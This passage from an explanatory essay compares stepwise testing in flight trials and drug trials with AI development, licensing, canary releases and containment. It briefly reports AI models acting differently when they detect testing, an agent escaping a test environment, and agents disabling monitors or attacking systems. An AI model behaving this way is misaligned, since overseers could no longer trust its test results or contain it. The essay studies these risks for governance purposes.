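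Later projects kept the same arrangement. In Have Remy, a 2025 project on evading missiles, dozens of agents competed in increasingly realistic simulations, and at least five advanced to about six live flights. Aerospace America describes an agent that, to turn left, rolled right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. Such a surprise is acceptable when the aircraft stays within its limits and someone can take over. In 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

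A newer system avoids the abrupt handover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and blends the two sets of commands accordingly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

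When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks. In five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force, and the software prevented it each time. The software is meant for AI pilots too, but these flights did not test it with one.

### Raising a drone's speed limit

In *Aero-VPA*, Yeonseok Lee (2026) plans a more conventional expansion for a small drone that an AI steers through forests. In an indoor arena with nets, the speed limit would rise from 1 to 3 and then 5 metres per second, but only after the drone had met the criteria for the previous level. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the first increase would multiply crash energy by nine and the second by 2.8.

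The drone has not flown yet because the plan also sets conditions that must be met before flights start. The computer must respond quickly enough on the real hardware, and the safety layer must pass tests in simulation. Neither test has taken place. Even with an added safety system, 22 to 43 percent of simulated missions ended in a crash, depending on the version of the AI.

The project also shows that a proxy test can be misleading. The first version of the AI matched an expert's recorded commands almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.02 metres per second, but failed all 60 simulated missions. It had learned to repeat its own last command. Repeating commands works on recordings, where an expert has already kept the drone on course, but not when the AI's own mistakes move the drone off course.

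Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, raised a real drone's speed without using separate levels. They let the drone speed up as its measured performance improved, and its top speed went from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. This approach is reasonable when the worst likely result is a broken drone.

### Licensing AI like drugs or aircraft

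Much of the discussion about general-purpose AI has been about who should approve a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments consider licensing the release of the most capable models, and possibly their development. It also advised developers to avoid large jumps in capability between generations, which is the closest this literature comes to a rule on step size. This advice is hard to follow because a developer, like the X-1 team, may learn the size of a step only after taking it.

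*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full procedure, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Before starting a very large training run, a company would have to apply for permission, submitting a timetable, its security measures and a forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions of use.

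Proposals for mandatory AI testing or approval vary in scope. *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, from CISAC, a Stanford security institute, draws on the history of drug safety law to argue for compulsory tests of only the largest models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering access to it online. In the United States, such rules could face a free-speech challenge that drug licensing does not, but the paper argues that an approval procedure would give developers enough legal protection.

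Tests need to proceed in small steps even when a regulator has approved them. The MHRA approved the TGN1412 trial, including the plan to dose eight men within two hours. *Certified Safe* comes closer to stepwise testing where it recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training, because a run could then be stopped early after a bad result.

A physician's essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, estimates that drug companies spend 50 to 90 percent of their research budgets on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The gap is probably smaller, because the drug figure includes spending on failed candidates and on trials of whether a drug works. The essay is more convincing on independent checks. Drug trials involve ethics committees, outside safety boards and doctors who can lose their licences, and most of these have no established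 equivalent in AI.

The essay also recommends larger samples. Small teams of experts usually test whether a model can help with an attack, and their failure is weak evidence of what thousands of other people could do. About 3,000 teams would have to try and fail before evaluators could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The essay assumes that capable attackers cost $1 million per team, so this would cost $3 billion.

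### Objections to the analogy

Drug trials and flight tests begin with a definition of harm. Doctors list the dose-limiting toxicities in advance, and the X-62A had its 200 limits. *Certified Safe* includes writing such a list for AI among the five main difficulties it identifies, along with designing reliable experiments to test each item. Developers could agree on some items now, such as breaking out of a test environment or disabling a monitor, but they would find it much harder to agree on how much help with biology or persuasion is too much.

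AI products also keep changing through updates, retraining and new surroundings, whereas a drug has a stable composition. For this reason, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against extending the drug analogy uncritically. The physician's essay instead argues that developers should test again after changes, as drug companies must. A possible compromise is the X-62A's approach, in which the software may change daily as long as the outer limits do not. That works only for hazards that an automatic system can recognise. Excessive g-force is easy to measure, but an AI agent's harmful plan may consist of steps that each look ordinary.

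Consent is a more fundamental difference. A volunteer in a drug trial agrees to the risk and can leave, and a test pilot knows what the job involves. If an AI agent attacks a hospital or bank, its patients or customers have not agreed to the risk and may never have used the product. Drug development offers little guidance here, because its safety tests concern the people who take the drug, not people someone else might poison with it. The lack of consent is a reason to accept less risk than in a phase I trial, but it doesn't make small steps less useful.

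The fourth objection is that a careful developer may lose to a careless one. Drug companies also compete, but none can legally sell an unapproved drug in the same market, so a licensing law for AI would answer part of the objection. It would not bind developers abroad, and it might miss models that a company uses only internally. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use as a challenge. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and help build its successor, whereas an unapproved drug earns its maker almost nothing.

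### The TGN1412 trial as a comparison

The general comparison with drug development comes from the works above. Applying it to the TGN1412 trial is new, and the sources below support only individual points.

Developers study small models because they are cheaper and safer, much as TeGenero studied macaques. Both substitutes can lack the feature that causes the harm. The macaques had no CD28 on the relevant cells, and a small model that cannot carry out a long cyberattack gives no evidence of whether a larger one would try. *Position* (2025) proposes that leading companies release "analog" models, 0.5 to 5 percent of the size of their largest ones, for outsiders to study. These would deliberately lack the large models' full abilities, to prevent misuse. They could help researchers develop inspection tools, but finding no problems in one would be weak evidence that the full model is safe.

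The analogy fails at the next step. TeGenero had no intermediate step between macaques and humans, and it could not test the drug on a whole human body without risking a person. An AI developer can train models of several intermediate sizes. It can also copy the finished model and test it thousands of times in a closed environment before any customer uses it.

Training compute, like TeGenero's dose in milligrams per kilogram, is easy to measure but a poor guide to the effect. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, is still based on the assumption that more pretraining compute is the main source of new abilities.

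But TeGenero could have calculated receptor occupancy with a one-line formula, and no such formula predicts dangerous abilities from compute. Also, unlike a drug dose, compute goes into the model rather than the people at risk. Their exposure depends on how many copies run, for how long, and with what access to other systems. A developer could increase each of these in steps without training a new model. For example, an agent might first be allowed to read files, then to edit them, and later to send messages or spend money.

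If a model has a fault that affects most users, releasing it to all of them on one day repeats the mistake of the drug trial that dosed six men in an hour. Software companies already use a form of sentinel dosing called the canary release, in which a few users get the new version first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends canary releases for AI agents, with an automatic return to the old version if, for example, data leaks or the agent shows an unusual pattern of actions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests limited releases with stopping criteria set beforehand.

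A canary release is easier to reverse than a sentinel dose. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, while the volunteers could not get the antibody out of their blood. This advantage disappears once people have downloaded the model's weights. Canary releases are also poor at revealing misuse. Suppose one user in a million would use a model for a serious attack. A trial release to 10,000 people has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, but a release to 100 million would reach about 100 of them.

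### The four conditions applied to AI

Stepwise testing works best when the hazard grows with whatever is being increased at each step, and for AI this is only partly true. More capable models can do more damage if they misbehave, but they do not necessarily misbehave more often. In Anthropic's December audit, for example, the largest Claude model scored better than the smallest. Total harm also depends on use. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold. A developer therefore has to limit growth in use as well as in capability.

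For stepwise testing to work, there should also be some warning before serious harm occurs. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are encouraging in this narrow sense, because they gave developers something to investigate before any AI had caused a catastrophe, as the G650's first roll did for Gulfstream. But nobody knows whether the next failure will be a larger version of the same behaviour or something new. Unlike a drug or a wing, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a good result can be falsely reassuring.

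The warning then has to come before the next step. Automated tests can find common faults within days, but 3,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to one in 1,000. At a million customer tasks a day, that could mean 1,000 failures daily. Problems that take longer to appear are even harder to catch in time. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, after the model was in use, and its study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones is too short for either kind of review.

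The last condition is that going one step too far must do limited harm. The X-62A met this condition because a safety pilot could take over while the aircraft was still inside its known envelope. A closed test environment is meant to limit harm from AI in the same way, but in 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from one. Anderljung and colleagues add that models can spread quickly beyond their developer's control, and no one can recall a stolen or published copy. Developers can do more to improve this condition than the other three, by testing the containment before putting a more capable model inside it. The X-62A team followed this order, since the aircraft's safety trips had been protecting pilots for more than 20 years before an AI agent flew it.
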